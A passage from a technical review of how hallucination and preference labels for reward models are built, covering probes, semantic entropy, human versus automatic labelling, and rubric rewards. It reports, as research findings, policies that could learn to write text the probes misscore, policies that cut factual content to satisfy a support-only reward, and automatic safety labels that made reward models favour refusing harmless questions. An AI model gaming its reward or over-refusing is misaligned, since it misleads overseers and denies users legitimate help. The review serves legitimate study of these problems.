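| FactTune with Wikipedia | 81.2% | 70.7% | 89.5% | 78.3% |

Confidence labels gave most of the benefit of Wikipedia labels on biographies, but a smaller share of it on medical questions. FActScore measured the results but did not supply the confidence labels, so the policy can't have gained by learning FActScore's mistakes. However, the biographies contained fewer correct claims than before, 10.6 instead of 13.8 for Llama-1 and 11.3 instead of 12.2 for Llama-2, whereas training on Wikipedia labels raised both numbers. One would expect this drop from labels that penalize subjects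 the model is uncertain about.

Tian and colleagues also tried grouping the answers with GPT-3.5 instead of matching words, and accuracy on biographies was 79.4%, compared with 84.0% for word matching. They suspect that word matching always errs in the same direction, which disturbs a ranking less than errors in both directions.

### Mistakes the model makes every time

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, and FactTune would give the false claim a perfect score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe confabulations as only a subset of hallucinations.

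*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured this weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models pick up from human writing and repeat with confidence. Semantic entropy over five samples was higher on average for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), as expected, but its AUC was only 0.58. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same benchmark. The internal values therefore contained information about correctness that the sampled answers didn't show.

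A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of internal values for one token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability of a hallucination. Only w and b need training. Probes are also much faster than sampling. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tested a slightly larger detector that reads internal values and found that it typically added 0.5% to the response time, while a detector that also compares sampled answers took 7 to 34 times as long.

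A probe has to learn from labels, however. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) derives them from semantic entropy, so the method needs no outside labels and the developer needs samples only during training. But the probe learns to predict disagreement among samples, and a mistake that the model always repeats produces none. Catching such mistakes requires labels from another source.

### LongFact++ and its labelled spans

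Obeso and colleagues get their labels from a web search. They start with LongFact++, a set of about 22,000 prompts that invite detailed factual answers: 20,000 questions on 1,000 narrow topics, about 1,000 requests for research with citations, 500 biographies and 500 court cases. LongFact++ contains no answers or labels. Each model the team studies writes its own answers, and the team instructs it in the prompt to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible.

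Claude 4 Sonnet then reads each answer, finds the shortest spans that name a person, place, date, quantity or source, and searches the web for each one. It labels each span "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and the team counts the last two as hallucinated. A real name in the wrong context also counts as unsupported. Because the labelling model can hallucinate too, the team discards any span that doesn't match the answer word for word. In one case, the model flagged a claim about an investment in Facebook that the answer never made.

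To check the labels, a person searched independently for evidence on 50 spans and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The team also planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the spans that were still correct. The team acknowledges that natural errors are probably harder to verify than changes to Wikipedia text.

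Every token in a span gets the span's label, and the probe learns to predict it. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and one that also slightly adjusted the language model reached 0.90. The second probe found 72% of the hallucinated spans while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. Asking a model whether a sentence in its own long answer contained a hallucination gave an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68.

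Probes worked nearly as well on text written by other models, with an AUC usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In these cases, the probe read the internal values of the model processing the text and had no access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. So "the model's own uncertainty" describes only part of what these probes detect. The rest must come from the text itself or from what the reading model knows.

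### Features as Rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, turns such probes into reward models. The policy is Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google.

Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 LongFact++ prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the checkable spans and looked each one up on the web twice. When the two verdicts differed, the label became "insufficient information". Of the roughly 5 million labelled spans, 65% were supported, 23% not supported and 12% had insufficient information. One probe learned to find where each span begins and ends, and another learned to predict whether Gemini would label it not supported. Both were trained on the internal values of a frozen copy of Gemma.

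The team then had Gemma respond to each unsupported span by maintaining, correcting or retracting the claim. Gemini, again with web search, graded the corrections and retractions. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error without adding another, while 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right claim. The team trained separate probes for corrections and retractions because a correction, unlike a retraction, requires supplying a true replacement as well as identifying what is doubtful.

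During reinforcement learning, the policy writes 32 responses to every span that the detection probe scores at 0.7 or more.

- A correction earns the correction probe's estimate of the chance that the error is fixed, kept between 0.1 and 0.95.
- A retraction earns 0.65 × (the retraction probe's estimate − λ), with the part in brackets kept in the same range.
- A response that doesn't name the specific error earns 0, and an unreadable one earns −0.2. Gemma itself judges both.

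λ starts at 0. It rises when more than 40% of responses are retractions and falls when fewer are, which stops the policy from always choosing the easier option. At λ = 0, an estimate of 0.8 gives a correction 0.80 points and a retraction 0.52. A correction that passes the first check for detail but fails a stricter one can't score more than 0.65.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their complete system, in which the probes keep running after training, reduces hallucinations by 58%. Whenever the probes flag a span, the policy writes 32 responses, the system uses the reward probes to pick one and inserts it into the answer, and the policy continues from there. The team's results in the table are averages over three runs.

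| Stage | Hallucinated spans per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting repaired spans and adding damaged ones | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points remain if someone uses the trained policy without the probes. The policy's answers contained 63.4 checkable spans on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve those points by saying less.

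The largest part, 35 points, comes from how the inserted text changes what the policy writes next. Prasad and colleagues think seeing its own corrections makes the model more cautious. Much of this effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, because the original Gemma hallucinates about 31% less when given the same probes and inserted responses. The insertions also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. In one, the policy correctly fixed a detail about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then wrote that it knew of no such case, and spent the rest of the answer describing the case and retracting what it had just written.

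The last 13 points are the net result of the repairs. In an average answer, the probes caught 5.4 hallucinations and the policy repaired 3.1 of them, but it also changed or retracted 0.9 correct claims. The trained policy never maintained a correct claim that the probes had wrongly flagged, whereas the original Gemma did so 29% to 44% of the time. This probably changed because the reward rules give the policy no reward for maintaining a claim.

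### What the probes save and what they inherit

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone. The probes cost $3,818 in computing time, about 90 times less. This leaves out the 659,000 graded corrections and retractions that the reward probes learned from. Grading those at the same price per search would add about $23,000, so for a single run the probes would cost about 13 times less, though later runs could reuse them.

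The probes extend outside labels to many more examples, but they don't remove the need for those labels. They learn to reproduce Gemini's labels, so if Gemini is consistently wrong about some kind of claim, the reward will be too. The 58% figure has the same limitation because Gemini also graded the final answers, with the same prompts. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand but doesn't report an error rate.

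Some published examples suggest that Gemini graded vague corrections leniently. In one, the policy had cited a 2010 study by "Weinberg et al." that didn't show what the policy claimed. The correction replaced the citation with a general statement that numerous studies support the link, and Gemini graded the error as fixed. A reward probe trained on such grades learns to score a vague replacement for a false claim as a full correction.

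### Whether the signal survives training

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and DPO made a small Qwen model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning kept confidence and accuracy well matched. The result points to a general risk of this kind of training, but it is not a direct test of FactTune, because the study's DPO pairs used wrong or empty answers as the rejected outputs and did not rank responses by confidence.

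A simple precaution is to take the signal from a model that doesn't change during training. Tian and colleagues took all their confidence samples from the original Llama-1-7B, even when training Llama-2. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the frozen copy of Gemma, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing the internal values that the probes read, though it could still learn to write text that the probes score incorrectly.

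There was little sign of this after 360 training steps. When the team used the probes to choose among 32 responses, about 55% of the chosen responses to real hallucinations succeeded, whether the probes read the frozen model or the trained policy. The team warns that the result could change with more training.

Gemma's written verdicts were a much worse signal than the probes. When the probes chose among 256 responses by the original model, 34% of the choices were successful, compared with 22% when Gemma rated the same responses from 1 to 10. A single response with no selection was successful 17% of the time. In an earlier version of the project, the team trained a policy on Gemma's ratings, and it hallucinated more than before.

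## Keeping people in the labelling loop

Most of the automatic methods described so far rely on human judgement at some stage. People wrote the criteria that language model judges apply and checked the 12,000 sentences that Gu and colleagues used to train their first labeller. According to the fifth view of where a trustworthy label can come from, this dependence is unavoidable, and automatic labels work only when developers anchor them to human ones.

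The best argument for keeping people in the labelling loop is that a labeller's consistent mistakes don't show in its own output, so someone has to compare its labels with labels from another source. If the labels record which answer people prefer, that source has to be people. The argument is weaker for factual claims, because those can be checked against a document.

People set the labelling criterion, such as whether truth matters more than detail. They also supply a verified seed set that shows how the criterion applies to real cases, and they correct the labels where the reward model fails.

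### Why more automatic labels don't remove a bias

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small set of human labels can correct a large set of automatic ones. In an invented example, an automatic judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. People label another 1,000 pairs and prefer the longer answer in 60% of them, while the judge prefers it in 70% of the same 1,000. The 10-point difference estimates the judge's bias, and subtracting it from the 70% in the large sample gives 60%. Another million automatic labels would make the 70% more precise but no closer to the human figure.

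The same correction works during training. At each step, the training procedure computes a gradient, which sets how the model's parameters should change. The corrected gradient is

human gradient on the small set + λ × (AI gradient on the large set − AI gradient on the small set).

The part in brackets averages zero, so it adds no bias for any value of λ. However, the human gradient always keeps its full weight, so the random error can't fall below a floor set by the number of human labels, n. Frankel and colleagues therefore let that weight, a, vary, and accept a little bias in exchange for less random error. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight is

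a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the judge's bias and S is the variance in the human gradients that the AI gradients don't predict. If S/n equals B², then a = 0.5. Nine times as many human labels would raise a to 0.9. For an unbiased judge, a = 0 and the human labels are unnecessary, but a developer still needs some human labels to find out that the judge is unbiased.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 divides the work

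For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs. They kept 26 million and used them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage covers fewer than a million pairs and runs for eight rounds, starting from a seed set of 80,000 pairs:

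1. Language models describe each pair. They give its task category, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what qualities the user wants, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. Annotators verify some of the pairs under a written protocol. They must use a search engine to check facts, and they may consult language models but can't leave the decision to them. Their verdicts are the "gold" labels.
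3. A reward model trains on "silver" labels, which come from language models, and the team tests it on the gold pairs.
4. For each gold pair, the system retrieves similar unverified pairs, and it retrieves more of them where the reward model did badly.
5. Several language models judge the retrieved pairs after reading up to eight similar pairs with human labels. Each model votes repeatedly, and the team combines the votes into new silver labels.

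Step 4 retrieves eight similar pairs if p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, is 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, otherwise. It therefore retrieves eight pairs after a wrong prediction, four after a correct prediction with p = 0.6, and one after a correct prediction with p = 0.9.

The second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. Language models judge a pair only if the best reward model from the first stage disagrees with its existing label, and their prompts again include human-labelled examples. The team also trains a separate reward model on gold labels alone and uses it as a second filter. People who reviewed samples of the results agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

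Human labels make up a small part of the data. Liu and colleagues put the number of fully verified pairs below 500,000, and it may be much lower. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the team's highest estimate of 70 cents each, the annotations would have cost less than $85,000.

### What the human labels added

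Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline with and without human guidance on an early version of the data. The scores are averages over reward model benchmarks.

| Training data | Seed set | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Curated by language models and a reward model only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Curated with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
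| Curated with human guidance, discarded pairs reversed and added | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, human guidance added 4.8 points. The team stresses a larger gap of 8 to 9 points, which includes the benefit of reversing the labels on discarded pairs. Reversal added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, which suggests that the guided pipeline was much better at finding labels that were backwards.

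A separate test of the first round had similar results. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the models similar human-labelled pairs improved on unguided filtering by 0.9 points, so this guidance recovered part of the benefit of human curation at little extra cost.

Human labels helped much more when annotators had instructions and tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score was 72.1 with the descriptions from step 1, and 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models. Each group of labels covered different pairs, and the original versions of these sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance.

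Of the finished reward models, the standard 8-billion-parameter version scored 84.6 on the factuality part of RewardBench 2, compared with 69.9 for the team's earlier model of the same size. The new model was also trained on far more data, so human guidance can't explain all of the improvement.

These experiments don't show that every judge needs human guidance. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run automatic curation at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time. The combined verdicts of all the language models in their pipeline beat their best reward model on two benchmarks of objective correctness (89.6 to 87.2 and 87.8 to 83.4), but lost on the other five, which mostly involve subjective preferences. Human guidance may therefore matter more for judging subjective preferences than for judging correctness.

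Later projects can also reuse the human work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses a Skywork reward model for reinforcement learning and adds no human labels.

### A dataset labelled only by people

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) relied entirely on human labelling. Its dataset has 40,476 pairs covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed software engineering experience. Annotators were encouraged to search the web but were not allowed to use language model tools.

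Three to five people judged each pair independently on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a short justification. They could also mark both responses as invalid, in which case the team dropped the pair. For each remaining pair, the team kept the three judgements closest to each other, and removed the pair if even those were far apart. The weighted kappa of 0.89 was calculated after this cleaning and gives small disagreements little weight, so it isn't directly comparable with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors.

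The best 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a reward model can recognise the better answer. The same base model scored at most 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on older datasets. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on hundreds of times more pairs, later reached 92.8% and 80.0%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of the popular public datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, which has human labels, scored 68.2 on average, and the one trained on a version of UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, scored 68.8. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but human labels showed no advantage in this comparison.

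Human labels didn't prevent a length bias either. The reward model trained on the English data preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual data, the rate fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

### When a model disagrees with the human label

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a reward model doesn't learn its human labels. They used an open reward model that had been trained on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 response pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of these pairs, the model still scored the response that people had rejected higher.

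The team then had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response as helpful or unhelpful and as harmless or harmful, and derived a preference from the marks. In 73% of pairs, the marks gave no preference. In the remaining pairs, how often the derived preference matched people's preferences depended heavily on what the reward model had done.

| Reward model's ranking, before and after training on the dataset | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the human label |
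|---|---|---|
| Matched the human label both times | 48% | 86% |
| Matched it only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched it only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched it | 18% | 34% |

When the reward model's preference didn't match the human label, GPT-4 Turbo's usually didn't either. The human labels may be wrong in these cases, or the two models may share a bias. Revel and colleagues partly blame noisy labels, since the responses in many of the pairs they read were hard to tell apart. The experiment has no third source of labels, so it can't show which explanation is right.

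Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human annotators often make up a preference on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Fact-checking is where the case for human labels is weakest. In the Skywork project, a single pair took up to five minutes, and the team concluded that language models with tools are far more efficient at checking facts, mathematics and code. It compared several ways of labelling with the existing gold labels:

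| Labeller | Agreement, objective pairs | Agreement, subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Language models with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favours the last method because the gold labels came from people who could use language models, and the retrieved examples came from the same gold set. Even so, people working alone were not clearly the best labellers.

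Using AI tools also makes it harder to say what counts as a human label. To save time, the Skywork team had language models mark responses as correct or incorrect before an annotator saw them. If a model wrongly accepts answer B's claim about the bridge's tram line, an annotator who trusts the mark will repeat the mistake, and it will be recorded as a human label. The check is more independent if the annotator looks up the bridge's history.

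### Replacing human labels in a safety dataset

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) tested whether automatic labels could improve on human ones for the same responses. Li, Gao and colleagues started with 400 safety rules written by GPT-4 and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of responses, a small model picks five rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses differ most. Llama-3-70B then scores both responses on those rules, and the one with the higher average becomes the chosen response.

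The team relabelled samples from the Anthropic dataset in this way and trained reward models on the new and the original labels. They tested the models on the safety part of RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, and averaged each result over two random samples.

| Pairs | Labels | Overall | Questions a model should refuse ("Do Not Answer") | Harmless questions with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
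| 1,000 | Automatic | 93.6 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| 1,000 | Human | 92.4 | 76.1 | 95.8 |
| 2,000 | Automatic | 93.5 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| 2,000 | Human | 92.5 | 75.6 | 95.4 |
| 5,000 | Automatic | 93.7 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | Human | 91.2 | 72.8 | 94.0 |

Across the benchmark's five categories and three sample sizes, the automatic labels won ten comparisons, tied two and lost three. All three losses were on harmless questions, so the automatic labels made the reward model favour refusal more often, even when an answer would have been better.

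This result concerns safety, not hallucination. A judge can usually recognise dangerous instructions just by reading them, but many false claims can't be detected without outside evidence.

### What the same money buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human-labelled and synthetic data at equal cost. The team priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic dialogue pair at about one cent, so $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations, and another model labelled each pair by a majority of 32 votes. The team trained three policies on the data with fine-tuning and DPO, without a separate reward model.

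No human dataset beat the synthetic data at any budget up to $1,000. On helpfulness, synthetic data brought most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. The human dataset HelpSteer3-Preference continued to improve the policies, and with 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three policies. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. The choice of human data also mattered, because training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three policies worse.

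These results are only indirect evidence about labels for reward models. The human and synthetic datasets differ in their conversations as well as their labels, and the language model that judged the final outputs may have favoured policies trained on another model's preferences.

Simply mixing human and synthetic data didn't combine their strengths. With $13,000 split between them, Llama-3.1-8B won 52% to 56% of comparisons on summaries, against 59% with human data alone and 72% with the best synthetic data. In these mixtures, both kinds of label counted as equally reliable. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports better results from using the clean labels to correct the judge's bias than from pooling them with the judge's labels. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small number of human labels, aimed at the cases where synthetic data fails,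 could raise its maximum performance more cheaply.

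## Labelling outputs that are valid but weak

A labeller can catch a false claim by checking it against a source, but this won't catch a vague answer, whose fault is what it leaves out. To spot the omission, the labeller has to know what a better answer would contain, which depends on the question. "The bridge opened in the 1930s" is a poor reply to someone who wants the year, but a good one to someone who wants to know whether the bridge is older than the Second World War.

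In the bridge example, hallucination labels rank A and C above B but don't rank A against C. These labels can even teach a reward model to prefer vagueness, because B differs from C not only in mentioning the tram line but also in correctly giving the year and the two real kinds of traffic. The reward model can lower its loss on that pair by penalising such details.

Policies can also learn to write fewer factual sentences when the reward depends only on whether every sentence has support. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models with such a reward, and the average number of factual sentences per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for one model and from 19.4 to 8.6 for the other.

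Developers can get the missing label by looking at where an output came from, requesting a worse answer, comparing outputs on several criteria in a fixed order, or checking outputs against a list of points that a good answer should cover.

### Labels from an output's origin

The cheapest approach is to assume that a better source writes better answers. Shen and colleagues describe three methods of this kind, which they treat as forerunners of RMBoost:

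- ALMoST (2023) gives the same prompt to a stronger and a weaker model and marks the stronger model's answer as chosen.
- RLCD (2023) gives one model two prompts, one asking for a good answer and one for a bad answer.
- West-of-N (2024) samples many answers from one model, then uses an existing reward model to mark the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

ALMoST's labels are right only when the stronger model writes the better answer, and even a clearly stronger model can often write the worse one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes reviews of code. On code with natural errors, human raters preferred its reviews to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Always labelling CriticGPT's review as chosen would therefore have contradicted the raters on about 37% of the pairs.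 The error rate should be lower when the two models are further apart, as GPT-4 and a model with 7 billion parameters would be, but a reward model also learns less from such pairs about the fine distinctions it has to make later.

West-of-N avoids this problem by scoring the answers themselves, but its labels depend on how the reward model was trained. Training on hallucination labels alone gives the model no basis for ranking C last, so the rejected answers will mostly be false ones.

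None of the three methods records why an answer was rejected. In the version of RLCD that Shen and colleagues tested on question answering, the prompt for a bad answer allowed it to omit needed information, go off topic or contradict the source. A rejected answer could therefore resemble B or C and get the same label.

### Asking for a worse answer

RMBoost makes the difference between the two answers more deliberate. It works in four steps:

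1. A language model answers the prompt.
2. The system decides, before a second answer exists, whether that answer will be the better or the worse one.
3. The model reads the first answer and a list of quality criteria, selects a few of them, and writes a second answer that is better or worse on those criteria.
4. As an optional check, a language model judges the finished pair, and the system drops the pair if the verdict contradicts the planned label.

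For question answering, the criteria are relevance and coherence, factuality and faithfulness, and completeness. A model that makes answer A worse only on completeness would write something like C, and A and C would then form the kind of pair that hallucination labels can't supply. But the published prompt lets the model choose the criteria, so a developer who wants many such pairs would have to specify completeness.

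Shen and colleagues explain the benefit by treating synthetic pairs as real pairs with the wrong weights. Suppose people would almost always prefer A to C, with only a 1% chance of the opposite verdict, and an automatic judge reverses the human verdict 10% of the time. The weight of a pair is the probability of its label under the judge, divided by its probability under human labelling. For the wrong label, that is

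(0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) / 0.01 = 10.8.

The wrong pair therefore counts almost eleven times as much as it would in human data. RMBoost fixes the label first, which is meant to remove this error, but its second answer comes from an unusual prompt. The weight becomes

β = P(second answer | editing prompt) / P(second answer | ordinary prompt).

If the editing prompt makes a particular vague answer four times as likely as usual, pairs with that answer count four times as much as they should. The method is worth using when this distortion does less harm than the judge's mistakes would. The team measured a median weight closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD.

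To compare the methods, the team generated pairs with PaLM 2 Large and trained reward models on them, with and without human-labelled pairs. The table shows how often the smallest Gemini reward model predicted the human preference.

| Source of synthetic pairs | Questions, synthetic only | Questions, with human pairs | Summaries, synthetic only | Summaries, with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
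| Judge's verdict (RLAIF) | 56.3% | 61.3% | 68.8% | 73.8% |
| West-of-N | 59.4% | 60.9% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| RLCD | 60.2% | 64.1% | 70.7% | 76.6% |
| RMBoost | 61.3% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 77.3% |

Human pairs alone gave 63.7% on questions and 74.6% on summaries, so RMBoost's pairs were useful when added to human pairs but could not replace them. RMBoost's lead over RLCD is also less consistent than the table suggests, since RLCD did slightly better in some tests with other reward models. In a pilot study with seven synthetic pairs for every human one, accuracy could fall.

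When the prompt asked only for a "good" or "bad" response instead of naming the criteria, accuracy on questions with human pairs fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with human pairs alone.

The approach relies on a model writing a worse answer when asked for one, which can fail when the first answer is already flawed. If the first answer is B and the model makes it less complete by dropping the tram line, the result is A, which is then labelled as rejected even though it is the better answer. Shortening a padded summary could cause the same mistake.

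The automatic check in step 4 contradicted about 25% of RMBoost's labels, compared with less than 5% of RLCD's. Shen and colleagues suspect that RLCD's pairs are easier to judge because they differ on only one criterion at a time, although the RLCD prompt they print for questions lists all three. An answer written from scratch to be bad may also be worse than an edited one, and so easier to identify. Skipping the check lowered accuracy only from 68.0% to 67.4% on questions and didn't change it on summaries, so either the extra mistakes did little harm to the reward model or many of the contradicted labels were right.

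### Comparing criteria in a fixed order

A developer can also label the policy's ordinary outputs, without planting weaknesses in them, by deciding in advance which criterion takes priority. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* for questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

They started with 100 questions written by experts, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a legal handbook. For each question, they built six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors, and the other three contained only distractors. Given only distractors, a model that kept to the passages should have declined to answer. Four open models, with 14 to 744 billion parameters, responded to each of the 600 combinations of question and passages, which gave 2,400 responses.

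A language model judge then labelled the responses:

1. It decided whether the response attempted an answer, abstained or was unusable.
2. For each attempt, it compared the claims with the supplied passages and marked the response as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted.
3. It compared the conclusion with the expert's answer and marked it as correct or incorrect.
4. It marked the response as complete if it included the rule, condition or exception needed to justify the conclusion.

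When the passages contain the answer, two responses are compared on these criteria in order, and the first difference decides the preference. When the passages don't contain the answer, only the first criterion applies, and a response that abstains is preferred to one that attempts an answer.

Under this rule, A beats C on completeness, because the two tie on every earlier criterion. C beats B because the tram line leaves B only partially supported. In the published example of a completeness pair, the question is whether a judge must excuse jurors who have seen publicity about a case. The rejected response is just "No," while the chosen one also explains that directions to the jury can usually deal with any prejudice.

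Four responses form six pairs, so the 600 combinations gave 3,600 comparisons. About two thirds were ties, which the team discarded. The remaining 1,220 pairs divide as follows.

| Criterion that decided the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Attempt or abstention, answer available | 610 |
| Attempt or abstention, answer not available | 347 |
| Support in the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

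Only 3% of the preferences concern responses that are valid but incomplete. This is partly because the criteria are applied in order, and a pair reaches the last one only if it ties on all the others.

The team had three more language models repeat the annotations, but no legal expert checked the labels. Rebuilding the pairs from the new annotations preserved the direction of 91.7% and reversed 1.2%. Most of the preserved pairs were among the 957 decided by whether a response was an attempt, a criterion on which the judges agreed almost perfectly. Franzone and colleagues report that 99.8% of those 957 kept their direction, which implies that only about 62% of the other 263 did. Most of the pairs that didn't keep their direction became ties instead of reversing. On single responses, the judges gave the same completeness label 91.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.72), so completeness was fairly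 clear to them once they had an expert's answer to compare with.

Some of the rankings in the fixed order are also questionable. When the passages contain the answer, any readable attempt ranks above an abstention, even if it contradicts the passages. With random distractors, 78.5% of responses attempted an answer but only 64.0% were supported, correct and complete. Nearly a fifth of the attempts were therefore flawed, yet each would have ranked above a response saying "the context is insufficient". In law, the lower-ranked abstention may often be the safer response. Franzone and colleagues accept that other rules could strike a different balance.

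### What balancing the lengths changed

The two responses in each of the many abstention pairs also differ greatly in length. Abstentions averaged 11 or 12 tokens and attempts about 94 to 104, so a reward model could learn to judge responses by length alone.

To prevent this, the team had a language model rewrite the short responses. When abstaining was right, the model rewrote the abstention as a refusal of two or three sentences that explained what was missing. When abstaining was wrong, it replaced the abstention with a confident answer that drew on general legal knowledge and ignored the passages. Besides balancing the length, this second change makes the rejected response an ungrounded answer, which might even be correct, instead of a needless refusal.

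The team trained Ministral-8B with DPO and used the average log-probability per token as its score for a response.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General pairs from another benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs as generated | 61.9% |
| General pairs and legal pairs as generated | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths | 81.8% |
| General pairs and legal pairs with balanced lengths | 84.9% |

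The team had rewritten the test pairs with the same prompts, so part of the gain of almost 20 points may come from the trained model learning to recognise the rewriting. On ContextualJudgeBench, which the team did not rewrite, accuracy was 73.7% with the original legal pairs and 72.7% with the balanced ones.

Balancing didn't solve the problem of weak answers either. The best version of Ministral-8B preferred the more complete response in 50.0% of question-answering pairs and 44.7% of summary pairs, up from 28.0% and 38.3% before training but still no better than chance. When the team read 40 of its errors, 55% involved completeness. Typically, the model preferred a bare conclusion to a response that also gave the statutes and exceptions. Franzone and colleagues blame the shortage of completeness pairs, since there are 25 pairs about abstention for each one. They suggest adding more completeness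 pairs or training a separate scorer for completeness.

### Checking coverage against a rubric

Wang and colleagues score completeness separately. For each question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash independently list the points that a good answer should cover, using a reference text if there is one. A third model merges the lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points, some required and some optional. A judge then marks each point as covered or missing.

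If an answer covers some but not all of the required points, its coverage score is

C = 0.8 × (required points covered / required points in total).

An answer that covers every required point scores 0.8, plus 0.2 times the share of optional points it covers. Optional points therefore can't make up for a missing required one.

Coverage alone doesn't penalise falsehood, so the team combines it with G, which is 0 if any sentence is unsupported or contradicted and 1 otherwise. Suppose the rubric for the bridge has three required points (the opening year, the road and the railway) and no optional ones.

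| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding only, G | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage only, C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Half of each, 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Answers A and C have the same grounding score, and A and B have the same coverage score. Adding the two scores ranks the answers A, C, B. Multiplying them would also put A first, but B and C would tie at zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the sum because it lets a long answer with one unsupported sentence keep its credit for coverage.

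They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with each reward, using 4,000 prompts. They used the judge's scores directly as the reward instead of training a reward model, although the same scores could also rank answers into preference pairs. One version of the reward gave grounding a weight of 0.5, coverage 0.4 and relevance 0.1. An answer earned the relevance portion if a judge preferred it to the untrained model's answer. In the table, "grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, and "coverage" is the average rubric score.

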